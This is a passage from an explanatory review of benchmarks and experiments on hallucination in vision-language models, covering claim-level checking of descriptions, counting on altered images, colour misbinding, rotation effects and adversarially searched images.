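| Average of all 29 models | 49.4% | 25.4% | 32.4% | 37.3% |

The two commercial models did much better than the open ones but had the same order of difficulty, with existence the easiest and counting the hardest. Both did worse on attributes than on positions, the opposite of what FINER found for smaller models. The two benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, because MIOH takes its attributes from one dataset and its positions from another, and the number of answer choices varies with the question.

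Showing a model several images at once also makes every task harder. When Min and colleagues asked existence questions one image at a time and combined the answers, every model they tried did better than when it saw the whole group together. A model can therefore fail a MIOH question even if it would have described each image correctly on its own, so GPT-5's 49.1% on counting does not mean that it miscounts the objects in half of all photographs. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better than these scores suggest.

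## Results from checking free descriptions claim by claim

When a model describes a photograph in its own words, no question determines which details it covers or suggests a false answer. It can leave out the number of candles, which a closed question would require it to give, but it can also add details that nobody asked about. Its score on yes/no questions may therefore make its descriptions seem more or less accurate than they are.

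CHAIR covers only objects, so researchers usually check a description's attributes, relations and numbers by splitting the text into separate claims and verifying each one.

### Tri-HE: turning an answer into triplets

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, Tri-HE, on their triplet definitions of object and relation hallucinations. It uses 300 photographs from GQA, a collection in which every image comes with a scene graph. GPT-4V wrote ten questions per image, each of which had to require inference, such as guessing the season from people's clothes. Three annotators removed bad questions and checked the triplets GPT-4V had supplied to explain its answers. The team used these triplets to enrich the scene graphs.

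The scoring has three steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the model's answer as a list of triplets.
2. A judge, also GPT-4, compares each triplet with the scene graph and a list of the objects in the image. It accepts a triplet that is in the graph or follows from it. The judge doesn't see the image.
3. If the judge rejects a triplet, it names the part at fault. A fault in either object is an object error, and a fault in the middle term is a relation error.

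The error rate of an answer is then

error rate = rejected triplets / all triplets

and the team averages this over the questions for each image and then over the images.

Suppose a model describes the birthday photograph with "A man sits behind a cake. He is blowing out the candles while a dog sits next to him."

| Triplet | Comparison with the scene graph | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (man, sits behind, cake) | The graph contains it | Accepted |
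| (man, blows out, candles) | The graph has both objects but not this relation | Relation error |
| (dog, sits next to, man) | The graph has no dog | Object error |

The description has an error rate of 67%, split evenly between object and relation errors. If the model correctly adds that the candles stand on the cake and that the man is wearing a shirt, the rate drops to 40%, although both false claims remain.

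With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaVA-1.5 had a relation error rate of 22.0% and an object error rate of 18.6%. The six open models in one comparison had relation error rates from 20.6% to 25.3%. Wu and colleagues concluded that relation errors are an even more serious problem than object errors.

That conclusion depends on the judge. OpenAI later withdrew the GPT-4 version that the team had used, so the team scored some further models with Meta's Llama-3.3 instead:

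| Model | Object errors | Relation errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 | 23.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.2% | 11.8% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 17.2% | 12.2% |

Here object errors are more common for all four models. The use of newer models can't fully explain this, because InternLM-XComposer2 had more relation errors than object errors when GPT-4 was the judge.

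Different judges would probably draw the line between object and relation errors in different places. In one Tri-HE example, LLaVA's description of a train station yields the triplet (location, suggests, popular spot for socializing). The judge counted this as an object error because the scene graph contains no popular spot for socializing, but calling it a relation error because of the word "suggests" would be just as reasonable. Tri-HE's questions ask for inferences, which invites claims of this sort, so its error rates also don't measure how often the same models go wrong in plain captions.

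It also found that relation error rates were 1 to 4 percentage points lower than overall for the 20% of object pairs each model mentioned most often. LLaVA-1.5's rate was 18.4% for these pairs, compared with 22.0% overall. This may be because models partly rely on how two objects usually relate, though annotators may also have recorded the relations of common pairs more completely.

### Atomic facts and invented events

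A triplet can keep a phrase such as "white cake" whole, so the colour is not checked separately. FaithScore, a measure from 2024, uses smaller units, so colours and numbers get their own verdicts. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as breaking a response into atomic facts and verifying them one by one. "A man in a blue shirt sits behind a white cake with five candles" contains at least six facts: there is a man, his shirt is blue, there is a cake, it is white, he is behind it, and it has five candles. If the image differs only in the number of candles, only the last fact is false.

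*Hal-Eval* has categories for errors about objects, attributes and relations, and another for invented events, in which a model makes up an object and then tells a story about it. In one example, a model describing zebras adds a kangaroo that is hopping nearby and seems to be looking for food. This error combines a nonexistent object with a false action and a false position.

To get examples of each type, the team had GPT-4 rewrite true captions to include a particular kind of error and mark where it was. In a random sample, about 30% of the results did not meet the team's criteria. After GPT-4 cleaned up the data, a manual check found that more than 97% did. The team then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on these examples, and about two million more from a smaller language model, to make a checker called Hal-Evaluator. It takes an image and a description, and outputs whether the description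 contains an error and, if so, which type.

The team then asked six models for short and long descriptions. These are the results for three of them on MSCOCO photographs:

| Model | Average length in tokens | Descriptions without errors | Invented events, as a share of faulty descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructBLIP | 10 | 89.1% | 8.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 81 | 35.5% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10 | 55.7% | 7.0% |
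| LLaVA-1.5 | 85 | 44.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4V | 22 | 92.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4V | 80 | 77.6% | 30.4% |

The last column shows a share of the faulty descriptions, not an error rate, and the same is true of the figures for Hal-Eval's other error types. The share for relations fell from 58.8% to 13.0% when LLaVA-1.5 wrote longer descriptions, but this doesn't mean that it described relations more accurately. The four shares add up to about 100% for both the shorter and the longer descriptions, so Hal-Evaluator apparently assigned each faulty description to a single type. A long description with both an invented kangaroo and a misplaced tree would count only once, perhaps as an event error.

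The results for invented events also show why the models' own descriptions need a separate test. When the team showed the models a caption and asked whether it was accurate, the average F1 was 54.3 for invented events and between 51.8 and 52.8 for the other error types, so invented events were no harder to reject and possibly a little easier. Yet when the models wrote long descriptions themselves, invented events accounted for 41% of the faulty descriptions on average.

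### How well models find real errors

Tri-HE and Hal-Eval both depend on a model to check the claims. Two benchmarks from 2026 test how well models do this, using human labels of errors that other models actually made.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) contains about 104,000 labelled sentences. Most came from ten models describing photographs, and the rest were prompts paired with images generated from them. The share of false sentences in the descriptions ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 26.6% for ShareCaptioner, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Attribute errors were the most common kind for many of the models, although this category includes actions as well as colour and size.

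The team then had a range of models rate each sentence from 0 to 100 for correctness. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 79.8%, GPT-5 77.9% and GPT-4o 65.9%. The models were worst at judging direction, meaning which way something faces, and number.

Finding the exact words that are wrong is harder still. In the same study, four models were given a false sentence, told that it contained an error, and asked to mark the wrong words. Only 24.2% of the passages marked by the best model matched the human labels, even though a fairly loose overlap counted as a match.

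DetailVerifyBench uses whole captions that average more than 200 words. Gemini-3-Pro described 1,000 images, including photographs, charts, film stills, posters and screenshots, and annotators corrected the mistakes and left the other wording unchanged. About 26% of the captions for nature photographs contained an error, compared with 90% of those for posters. For a second version, Wang and colleagues planted errors in the corrected captions and discarded any that GPT-5.2 could spot from the text alone.

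A model under test has to copy out the caption and put tags around the false words. The best F1 on real errors was 0.13, for Qwen3.5-397B, and Gemini-3.1-Pro got 0.12. The next table shows the share of false words that these two models marked, by type of error:

| Type of error | Qwen3.5-397B, real | Qwen3.5-397B, planted | Gemini-3.1-Pro, real | Gemini-3.1-Pro, planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
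| Text in the image | 38% | 89% | 37% | 87% |
| Material | 37% | 67% | 22% | 57% |
| Number | 26% | 65% | 17% | 59% |
| Colour | 22% | 79% | 11% | 73% |
| Spatial relation | 14% | 69% | 13% | 62% |

Spatial relations were the most common real errors in the set and among the hardest to find. Planted errors were much easier to find, although the team had tried to make them difficult. Benchmarks that insert errors into true captions, as Hal-Eval does, may therefore overstate how well checkers find a model's real mistakes. The models ranked similarly on real and planted errors, so planted errors are still useful for comparing checkers.

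The tagging format may explain some of the low scores. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 7% of the planted false words, while Gemini-3.1-Pro marked 66%. A gap that large seems to reflect how the models handled the task more than what they can see.

### Warning signs inside the describing model

A different approach is to look for signs of error in the model that writes the description. GLSim, the method that Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, propose, needs no outside judge. It takes the model's internal vector for an object word and makes two comparisons. The global one measures how similar the word's vector is to the vector for the last token of the prompt, which carries information about the whole scene. For the local one, it finds the image patches that most strongly predict the word and averages their similarity to it. The final score is a weighted sum,

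score = w × global + (1 − w) × local

with w at about 0.6 for most of the models tested. A low score suggests that the object isn't there. At a birthday party, "dining table" may fit the scene well and get a high global score, but if no patch looks like a table, the local score will be low.

Park and Li mainly tested the method on objects, because there were no comprehensive benchmarks for detecting attribute and relation errors token by token in free text. DetailVerifyBench has since filled part of that gap. They did run a small extension on captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs, averaging the score over phrases such as "a red car" or "a cat sitting on a table". These are the AUROC figures, with the results for objects from their main experiments:

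| Model | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7% | 77.2% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.8% | 78.1% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.0% |

The method works better than chance on objects, attributes and relations, but does worst on relations. However, people labelled the objects, while GPT-4o labelled the attributes and relations. GPT-4o was a mediocre checker on HalDec-Bench, so some of the drop from objects to relations may come from wrong labels.

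The extension also tested a much simpler warning sign, the probability the model assigned to its own words. Its AUROC was between 55% and 61% for attributes and relations, not much better than guessing. These models assigned false details nearly the same probability as true ones, so showing users the probabilities would not help much.

### Judges with the same blind spots

A checker may miss an error for the same reason that the describing model made it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Gemini-3-Pro's caption of a Mac screenshot listed a Safari icon that was not in the dock. Safari is normally there, and most of the models that checked the caption missed the mistake. Saito and colleagues found a more general sign of this problem when they measured the probability Llama-4 assigned to each sentence as text. They paired the sentences with random images to reduce the influence of the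 picture, and the false sentences were more probable than the true ones. A checker that relies on its language prior will tend to accept these false sentences.

Models also rate their own writing more leniently. GPT-4o gave its own false sentences higher ratings than Llama-4's false sentences. Gemini-3-Pro had an AUROC of 83.0% on Llama-4's descriptions but only 54.2% on its own. Leniency explains only part of Gemini's low score, because GPT-5 reached only 60.4% on the same descriptions. Stronger models seem to make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any checker to find. In a sample of 539 sentences, 97% of the human labels were right, but only 7.6% of Gemini's sentences count as false, so a few wrong labels could also pull every checker's score towards 50%.

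Checkers also gave higher ratings to sentences from the beginning of a description, whether or not they were true, even though they saw each sentence alone. Opening sentences did contain fewer errors, so the higher ratings were reasonable on average, but they made the errors there harder to catch.

Tri-HE avoids some of these problems by using a judge that reads the scene graph instead of looking at the image. On 20 images, its error rates correlated with human ratings at between 0.43 and 0.81, depending on which model had written the answers. This is decent support for the overall rates. But the human raters scored whole responses on a five-point scale, so the comparison doesn't test whether the judge can tell object errors from relation errors, which is where GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 seem to differ. Hal-Eval's generative evaluation had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.18 for CHAIR. Hal-Evaluator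 is a retrained version of LLaVA-1.5, one of the models it grades, and may have inherited weaknesses from it.

### Missing relations and missing claims

A judge that relies on a scene graph can misjudge claims when the graph is wrong or incomplete. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair can have several true relations, so no annotator will write them all down. If the graph for the birthday photograph doesn't record that the man is looking at the candles, the judge may count a correct mention of this as a relation error. Objects are much easier to list in full, so gaps in the graph probably inflate relation errors more than object errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some GQA graphs leave out relations needed to answer their questions. They kept only images with at least five recorded relations and added triplets from the checked answers, which reduces the problem but can't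 remove it.

Error rates also ignore what a description leaves out. "A man sits behind a cake" contains no errors, but it doesn't mention the shirt, the candles or whether he is blowing them out. A fair comparison needs two numbers:

error rate = false claims / all claims made

coverage = true facts mentioned / facts worth mentioning

How much of an image a description covers is hard to measure because someone has to decide which facts are worth mentioning. But if coverage isn't measured, a model can improve its score by claiming less. In Hal-Eval, 89.1% of InstructBLIP's ten-token descriptions were free of errors, compared with 77.6% of GPT-4V's 80-token descriptions. When InstructBLIP also wrote about 80 tokens, its figure fell to 35.5%.

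Counting errors per sentence corrects for length, but it doesn't show how much a model tells the user. On HalDec-Bench, CogVLM and GPT-4o had nearly the same share of false sentences, 8.5% and 8.2%. CogVLM wrote 3.7 labelled sentences per image, about 3.4 true and 0.3 false, while GPT-4o wrote 6.4, about 5.9 true and 0.5 false. Someone who can't see the picture might prefer either model, depending on whether a missing detail or a wrong one would do more harm.

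## Experiments with altered images, including counting

When a model answers that a dog in a photograph has four legs, it may have counted them or relied on the fact that dogs have four legs. Both lead to the same answer, so an ordinary photograph can't show which the model did. Researchers therefore change one fact in the picture, producing what they call a counterfactual image. If the dog now has five legs, the answer "five" is evidence that the model used the image, while "four" suggests that it relied on its language prior. An answer such as "six" looks like an ordinary miscount.

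Altered images work well for testing counting, because many familiar things have a well-known number of parts and people rarely dispute the right answer. Studies of attributes and relations have altered images in looser ways, by cropping, rotating or blurring them, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first checked that the models knew the subjects by asking about 66 unaltered pictures, and every model answered every question correctly.

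For the animal test, an image generator added one leg to pictures of 91 animals, which gave 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The team then asked, "How many legs does this animal have?" The models were right 2.1% of the time on average, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's usual number of legs. Gemini-2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got one right. The other six tasks followed the same plan:

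| Task | What the team altered | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | Added one leg | 2.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed the number of stripes, circles or similar elements | 6.1% |
| National flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 9.3% |
| Chess and Chinese chess | Removed or replaced one piece | 26.3% |
| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Changed half of the images so that the well-known answer was wrong | 50.9% |
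| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | 22.4% |

Accuracy averaged 17.05% over the seven tasks, and 75.7% of all answers matched the usual one. The illusion task raised the average accuracy because it used yes/no questions and half of its images were unaltered. Accuracy was 23.7% on the altered illusions alone and averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks.

Difficulty seeing small details probably explains some of the failures. The models scored 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on shoe logos, and a car's badge takes up much less of the picture. A Go board normally has 19 lines in each direction, which a person would need some care to count, and no model gave the right number for an altered board. Difficulty seeing detail seems less likely to explain the errors in counting legs, since people could count them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

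A pattern within an image can apparently mislead a model in much the same way as general knowledge about dogs. The team invented grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in a cell rises towards the centre, so no model could have memorised them. When models miscounted the cell that broke the pattern, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that fit the surrounding pattern.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Accuracy was 100% on the original images and 25.1% on the altered ones. The right answer for the altered images was always "no", so the models' tendency to agree with the question may explain part of this drop. It can't explain the errors on the open question about legs, because that question doesn't include a number to agree with.

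### CounterCount

A later benchmark, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), avoids several of these complications by using mostly small numbers and clearly visible parts. For each pair, an image generator made a realistic picture of a familiar subject, such as a cat with one tail, then changed the number of tails while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The team checked every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. The final set has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from giraffes and cottages to flags and currency symbols.

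Each question has four options: the true number, the usual number and two others. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five. The team left out yes/no questions to avoid the bias towards "yes".

Alzahrani and colleagues tested 14 open models of up to 32 billion parameters and two commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On average, the 16 models got 91.6% right on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People got 98.9% right on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B. A high score on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model counts from the image.

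The human scores are slightly inflated. They come from the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. Each person also had to pass a short qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that odd animals might appear. But when the team told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, the models' average rose only slightly, to 53.8%.

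### Why the wrong answers matter

On the altered images, the models gave the true number in 49.5% of answers, the usual number in 39.1% and another number in 11.4%. The usual number thus made up 77% of the errors (39.1 / 50.5).

The models chose the usual number more than twice as often as they would have by miscounting at random. If the three wrong options were equally likely, the usual number would make up a third of the errors, or 50.5 / 3 = 16.8% of all answers.

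People and machines tend to miscount by one, though, so their errors aren't random. Suppose a dog has five legs and the options are three, four, five and six. If near misses are split equally between four and six, four gets half of the errors instead of the third it would get at random. If the model tends to overlook a leg, four gets nearly all of them. A picture with one added part therefore can't show whether the model relied on its memory of normal dogs or missed a leg.

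Pictures with a part removed are better evidence. To answer "four" about a three-legged dog, a model has to report a leg that isn't there, whereas overlooking a leg should lead it to answer "two". In CounterCount, models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of answers when the edit had removed parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it had added them. If overlooked parts explained the errors, the usual number would be more common after additions. The four answer options don't explain the overall result either, since models gave the usual number in 39.3% of answers when they had to supply a number themselves.

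A rough calculation can divide the errors between memory and miscounting. Let r be the share of answers that a model recalls without counting, m the share that it miscounts, and q the share of miscounts that happen to land on the usual number. Then

usual number = r + q · m = 39.1%

other wrong number = (1 − q) · m = 11.4%

With random miscounts, q is 1/3, which gives m = 17.1% and r = 33.4%. If half of the miscounts give the usual number, m is 22.8% and r is 27.7%. On these assumptions, the models recalled the number for roughly three in ten altered images. They counted in the rest and were right about 70% of the time. Treating recalling and counting as entirely separate is a simplification, and a stronger tendency to overlook parts would lower r for the images with added parts. But the calculation suggests that memory is the larger problem in this set and that poor counting is also substantial.

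On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when the true number was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On ordinary images, it ranged from 76% to 100% with no downward trend. Seven things are harder to count than two in either kind of image, so a model that was counting should get worse on ordinary images too as the number rises. The lack of a decline also suggests that much of the 91.6% accuracy came from recall.

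The mix of answers also varies with the subject. For insects and other crawling creatures, the models gave the usual number in 73% of answers and were right in 20%. For houses, they gave the usual number in 9% and were right in 82%. This would make sense if the models were answering from memory, since every beetle has six legs but the number of chimneys varies from house to house.

### Counting when memory gives no answer

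Models count poorly even when general knowledge doesn't determine the answer, as with the number of bowls on a particular table, so the language prior can't be the only problem. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on yes/no questions from a benchmark called PhD. On ordinary images, the models averaged 69.8% on counting, where random guessing would get about 50%. They averaged 84.8% on objects, 85.6% on attributes and 78.2% on positions. Only questions about sentiment had a lower average, 67.6%, and those are partly a matter of opinion.

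Vo and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a very small model, LLaVA-OneVision with a half-billion-parameter language model. The model had to tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones and, separately, four plain rectangles from five. It got 49.7% of the animals right, no better than chance, and answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged ones. It did better on the rectangles, which have no usual number, but still got only 65.5% right on this easy task. So the model's memory of how many legs animals usually have made its counting worse, but it also couldn't reliably tell four from five without that interference.

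Chen and colleagues ran an object detector, a program that draws a box around each object it finds, on ordinary images and added its list of objects to the prompt. Four of the five models gained 6.2 to 7.5 points on counting, while InternVL3.5-1B lost 1.5. The best, Ovis2.5-2B, rose from 74.7% to 81.3%. The detector alone scored 72.8%, so that model wasn't merely copying the list. In one example, where one bowl partly hid another, Qwen3-VL-2B kept rechecking the image and reached an answer only when it had the list. The list may supply objects that the model missed, or text may just be easier to count than image patches, so the gain doesn't show where the original failure occurred.

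Misleading text lowers accuracy more than the detector's list raises it. When the team added a false description of the image to the prompt, average accuracy fell by 25 points on counting and 8 points on objects. Accuracy on attributes also fell by 25 points on average, mainly because Molmo2-4B dropped from 85.2% to 15.1%. Here the conflicting information came from the prompt rather than from memory, but the models again tended to give answers that contradicted the image.

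One result from the same benchmark seems to contradict CounterCount. The five models averaged 84.8% on counting in AI-generated pictures that defy common sense, 15 points higher than on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest that generated images have cleaner layouts. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two sets of pictures show different scenes, and a picture can defy common sense without changing the number in question. CounterCount compares two versions of the same scene, so it is much better evidence about the effect of an unusual number.

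### What makes models rely less on the usual number

When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names in CounterCount's questions with general ones, so that "this parrot" became "this animal", accuracy barely changed. The models evidently recognised the parrot from the picture, so the name in the question was not what triggered the usual answer. However, when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", at the top of each image, accuracy fell by about 4.5 points.

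Models answer more accurately when the subject is harder to recognise. Vo and colleagues removed or changed the image backgrounds, and for animals they cropped the picture to the legs. Average accuracy over the seven tasks rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. The fall in usual answers is about twice the rise in accuracy, so many answers must have changed from the usual one to a different wrong one, which means the models often miscounted even when memory influenced them less.

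Alzahrani and colleagues instead kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. This raised accuracy by 4.3 points, about as much as warning the models that images might be altered. The effect may be smaller because the parts themselves can still identify the subject, as a feathered wing identifies a bird.

Longer reasoning also has a modest effect. Four open models gained 3.8 points on CounterCount when the team let them reason before answering. In the earlier study, the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues interpret the fall as overthinking, but harder pictures may also lead to longer reasoning, so the length may not have caused the errors. OpenAI's o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions. When o4-mini had software tools to crop and zoom, it used them on only 30% of the questions.

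Attention gives a hint about what goes wrong inside the models. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, the token that produced the answer gave 35% more attention to the parts in question than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 20%. Alzahrani and colleagues then raised that attention directly. Before the model turns its raw attention scores z into weights, they changed the scores of the relevant patches to

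z′ = z + log α

which multiplies the influence of those patches by α, set to 2 or 3, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In some settings they also hid the other patches from the selected parts of the network. All 14 open models improved, by 3.3 points on average.

The change adds no information to the image, so the team concludes that the evidence was available but underused. However, the method needs people to draw boxes around the parts, and these boxes tell the model where to look. The team also tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best one, so 3.3 points is an upper estimate. A model that gives the usual number could be showing either override or unsupported assertion. It may encode the fifth leg and answer "four" anyway, or it may never encode the leg and answer from what it learned about dogs in training. Vo and colleagues have some evidence for override in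 their small LLaVA model, since a simple classifier could recover the number of legs from its encoder's vectors.

### Giving one object its neighbour's colour

If a photograph shows a red, a white and a blue car in a row and a model answers that the middle car is red, an existence test would not detect the error, because the picture contains both a car and something red. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of attribute error with 524 images, each showing three to six objects of the same kind in different colours. Its 9,580 questions ask for the colour of an object at a given position, the position of an object with a given colour, the colour of the object next to another one, or whether a statement such as "the middle car is red" is true.

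They call a wrong answer that fits another object in the group a misbinding, and measure

misbinding rate = answers that fit another object in the group / all questions

The rate was 19.8% on average for five open models and 7.6% for two commercial ones. To see whether the other objects caused the errors, the team cropped the image around the target and simply asked for its colour. They did this for the 4,261 questions about a single object's colour:

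| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Misbinding, all questions | Misbinding, colour questions, whole image | Misbinding, colour questions, cropped image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
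| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Cropping halved the rate for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniCPM, which is good evidence that these two models confuse objects with one another. The other rows cast doubt on the measure. Cropping removes most of the neighbouring objects, so a model can hardly copy their colours, yet InternVL3's rate stayed at 13.4% and Gemini's rose. Some crops still contain part of a neighbour, but many of these answers are probably misread colours that happen to match another object, as when a model calls a dark grey car black and another car in the full image is black. If so, many of the matches counted for the stronger models are coincidental.

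About 81% of misbindings came from an object right next to the target, and Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that neighbours compete. Chance alone would produce about 60% over the whole set, because most of the groups have only three objects. In a row of n objects, a randomly chosen other object is next to the target with an average probability of 2/n, which is 67% for three objects and 33% for six. The observed figure is still some 20 points higher than chance, but this may have a simpler cause than competition. One type of question asks for the colour of "the car to the right of the red car", and a model that repeats "red" has named a neighbour's colour. A model could also pick the wrong car and report that car's colour correctly, which would be an error of position.

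### Rotated and noisy images

For relations, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, took questions from three benchmarks, R-Bench, MMRel and Reefknot, and turned the images by 90 degrees. The questions and the correct answers stayed the same. These are the accuracies before and after a clockwise turn:

| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
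| Reefknot, yes/no | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
| MMRel, yes/no | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |

Some of the new errors may not be errors. If a picture shows a dog to the left of a cat, rotating it 90 degrees clockwise puts the dog above the cat. A model that then answers "no" to "Is the dog left of the cat?" has described the rotated picture correctly, but its answer is marked wrong because it is scored against the original label. Shin and colleagues argue that people mentally turn the picture upright and so give consistent answers. That is reasonable for relations that belong to the scene, such as a cup standing on a table or a boy eating a pizza. But "left of" usually refers to the picture as the viewer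 sees it, so a person could fairly answer either way.

Scores on MMRel, which has many questions about left and right, fell by 31 to 38 points. This large drop may be partly due to the labels. A model that reads positions from the rotated picture would reject both "the dog is left of the cat" and "the cat is left of the dog", and the old labels would mark one of those answers wrong. Separate scores for positions, actions and comparisons could show whether the labels contributed to the drop, but the paper reports only totals for MMRel. Claude's 30.5% is well below what random guessing would give, so its wrong answers must follow some pattern, such as answering "no" when most of the labels are "yes".

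The smaller drops on Reefknot are easier to interpret, because more than half of the Reefknot questions used here concern actions or states, which rotation leaves unchanged. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was rotated made almost no difference. When a separate program detected the rotation and turned the image upright first, accuracy returned to within half a point of the original. So GPT-5.1 could identify these relations in upright images but failed to correct for the rotation itself.

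The team also tested five open models on R-Bench. Four of them lost between 1 and 6 points when the images were rotated. The fifth, DeepSeek-Janus 7B, scored 64.66% whether the images were upright, turned clockwise or turned anticlockwise. The identical scores aren't evidence of robustness, because even a robust model should change a few answers over 3,466 questions. The model may have given the same answer every time, in which case 64.66% is the share of questions for which that answer is right, or a fault in the test may have kept the rotated images from reaching it. If it did give the same answer every time, the other open models' scores of 78% to 81% on upright images are also less impressive, because a model could get nearly 65% without using the image.

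Adding noise to an image doesn't move the objects in it, so the original answers stay valid. With mild blurring, pixelation, random speckles or stronger colours, GPT-5.1's accuracy on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions fell by 9 to 12 points for questions about positions, but by about 3 for those about actions and states. This fits the earlier finding that models can often guess an action from the answer options. On yes/no questions, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points for positions and 3 to 6 for actions and states.

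On MMRel, the same kinds of noise lowered GPT-5.1's score by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Noise had very little effect on R-Bench, where GPT-5.1 scored 80.2% on clean images and between 2.1 points lower and 0.7 points higher on noisy ones. The paper lists drops of 9 to 12 points for R-Bench, but these seem to be an error, because they match the difference from GPT-5.1's score on clean MMRel images, 89.8%.

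### Images designed to cause false answers

The experiments so far changed images in a fixed way and then looked at the answers. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, work backwards from the false answer they want. They start with a photograph in which a model correctly sees no knife, for example, and search for a similar picture that makes the model answer "yes". They don't edit pixels directly. Instead they adjust the image's CLIP vector c, starting from the original vector c₀, to minimise

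loss = −log p("yes") + λ₁ · similarity(c, "knife") + λ₂ · ‖c − c₀‖²

The first term rewards a false "yes". The second penalises vectors that resemble a description of a knife, to stop the search from adding a knife, and the third keeps the picture close to the original. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims. An image generator then turns the vector into a picture, and an object detector discards the picture if it finds a knife there. In one successful example, the stem of a banana had come to look a little like the edge of a blade.

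For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method worked on 2,816 of 9,423 photographs, or 29.9%. Two thirds of these pictures also misled GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, so different models seem to respond to similar cues. The pictures with extra legs contained clear evidence for the right answer, but this search adds misleading evidence, which makes misperception a more likely cause of these errors. The detector isn't a perfect safeguard, since in 14% of human responses to the Qwen2.5-VL pictures, people did not agree that the object was absent.

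In a small extension, the team applied the method to five questions about attributes and relations:

| Question | Starting images | False "yes" after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the boat near the shore? | 53 | 55% |
| Is the vase transparent? | 93 | 39% |
| Is the clock hanging on the wall? | 74 | 36% |
| Is someone holding a knife? | 100 | 16% |
| Is the bottle made of glass? | 67 | 15% |

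The average is 32.2%, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe as comparable to the 29.9% for objects. This average gives each question equal weight, while the rate over all 387 images is about 30.5%. Results for the five questions ranged from 15% to 55%, so a different choice of questions could easily have produced a much higher or lower average.

A more serious problem is that nobody checked whether the answers were still false. The team didn't use an object detector here, because it can't judge whether a boat is near the shore. The search may have moved the shoreline closer or made the vase look like glass, in which case "yes" would be correct. The extension shows that the method can change answers about attributes and relations, but 32.2% is not a reliable estimate of how often it causes errors.

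## Trials of decoding fixes: do they work beyond invented objects?

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog has probably relied on its language prior more than, or instead of, the image. Contrastive decoding, the best known of the decoding fixes, may help. It estimates the scores the model would give each possible token if the image were barely visible, and subtracts them from the model's actual scores. Decoding fixes change how the software chooses each token but not the model's parameters, so anyone can try them on an open model without retraining it. Researchers designed most of them to stop models from inventing objects, and tested them on POPE.

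### Subtracting the answer to a noisy image

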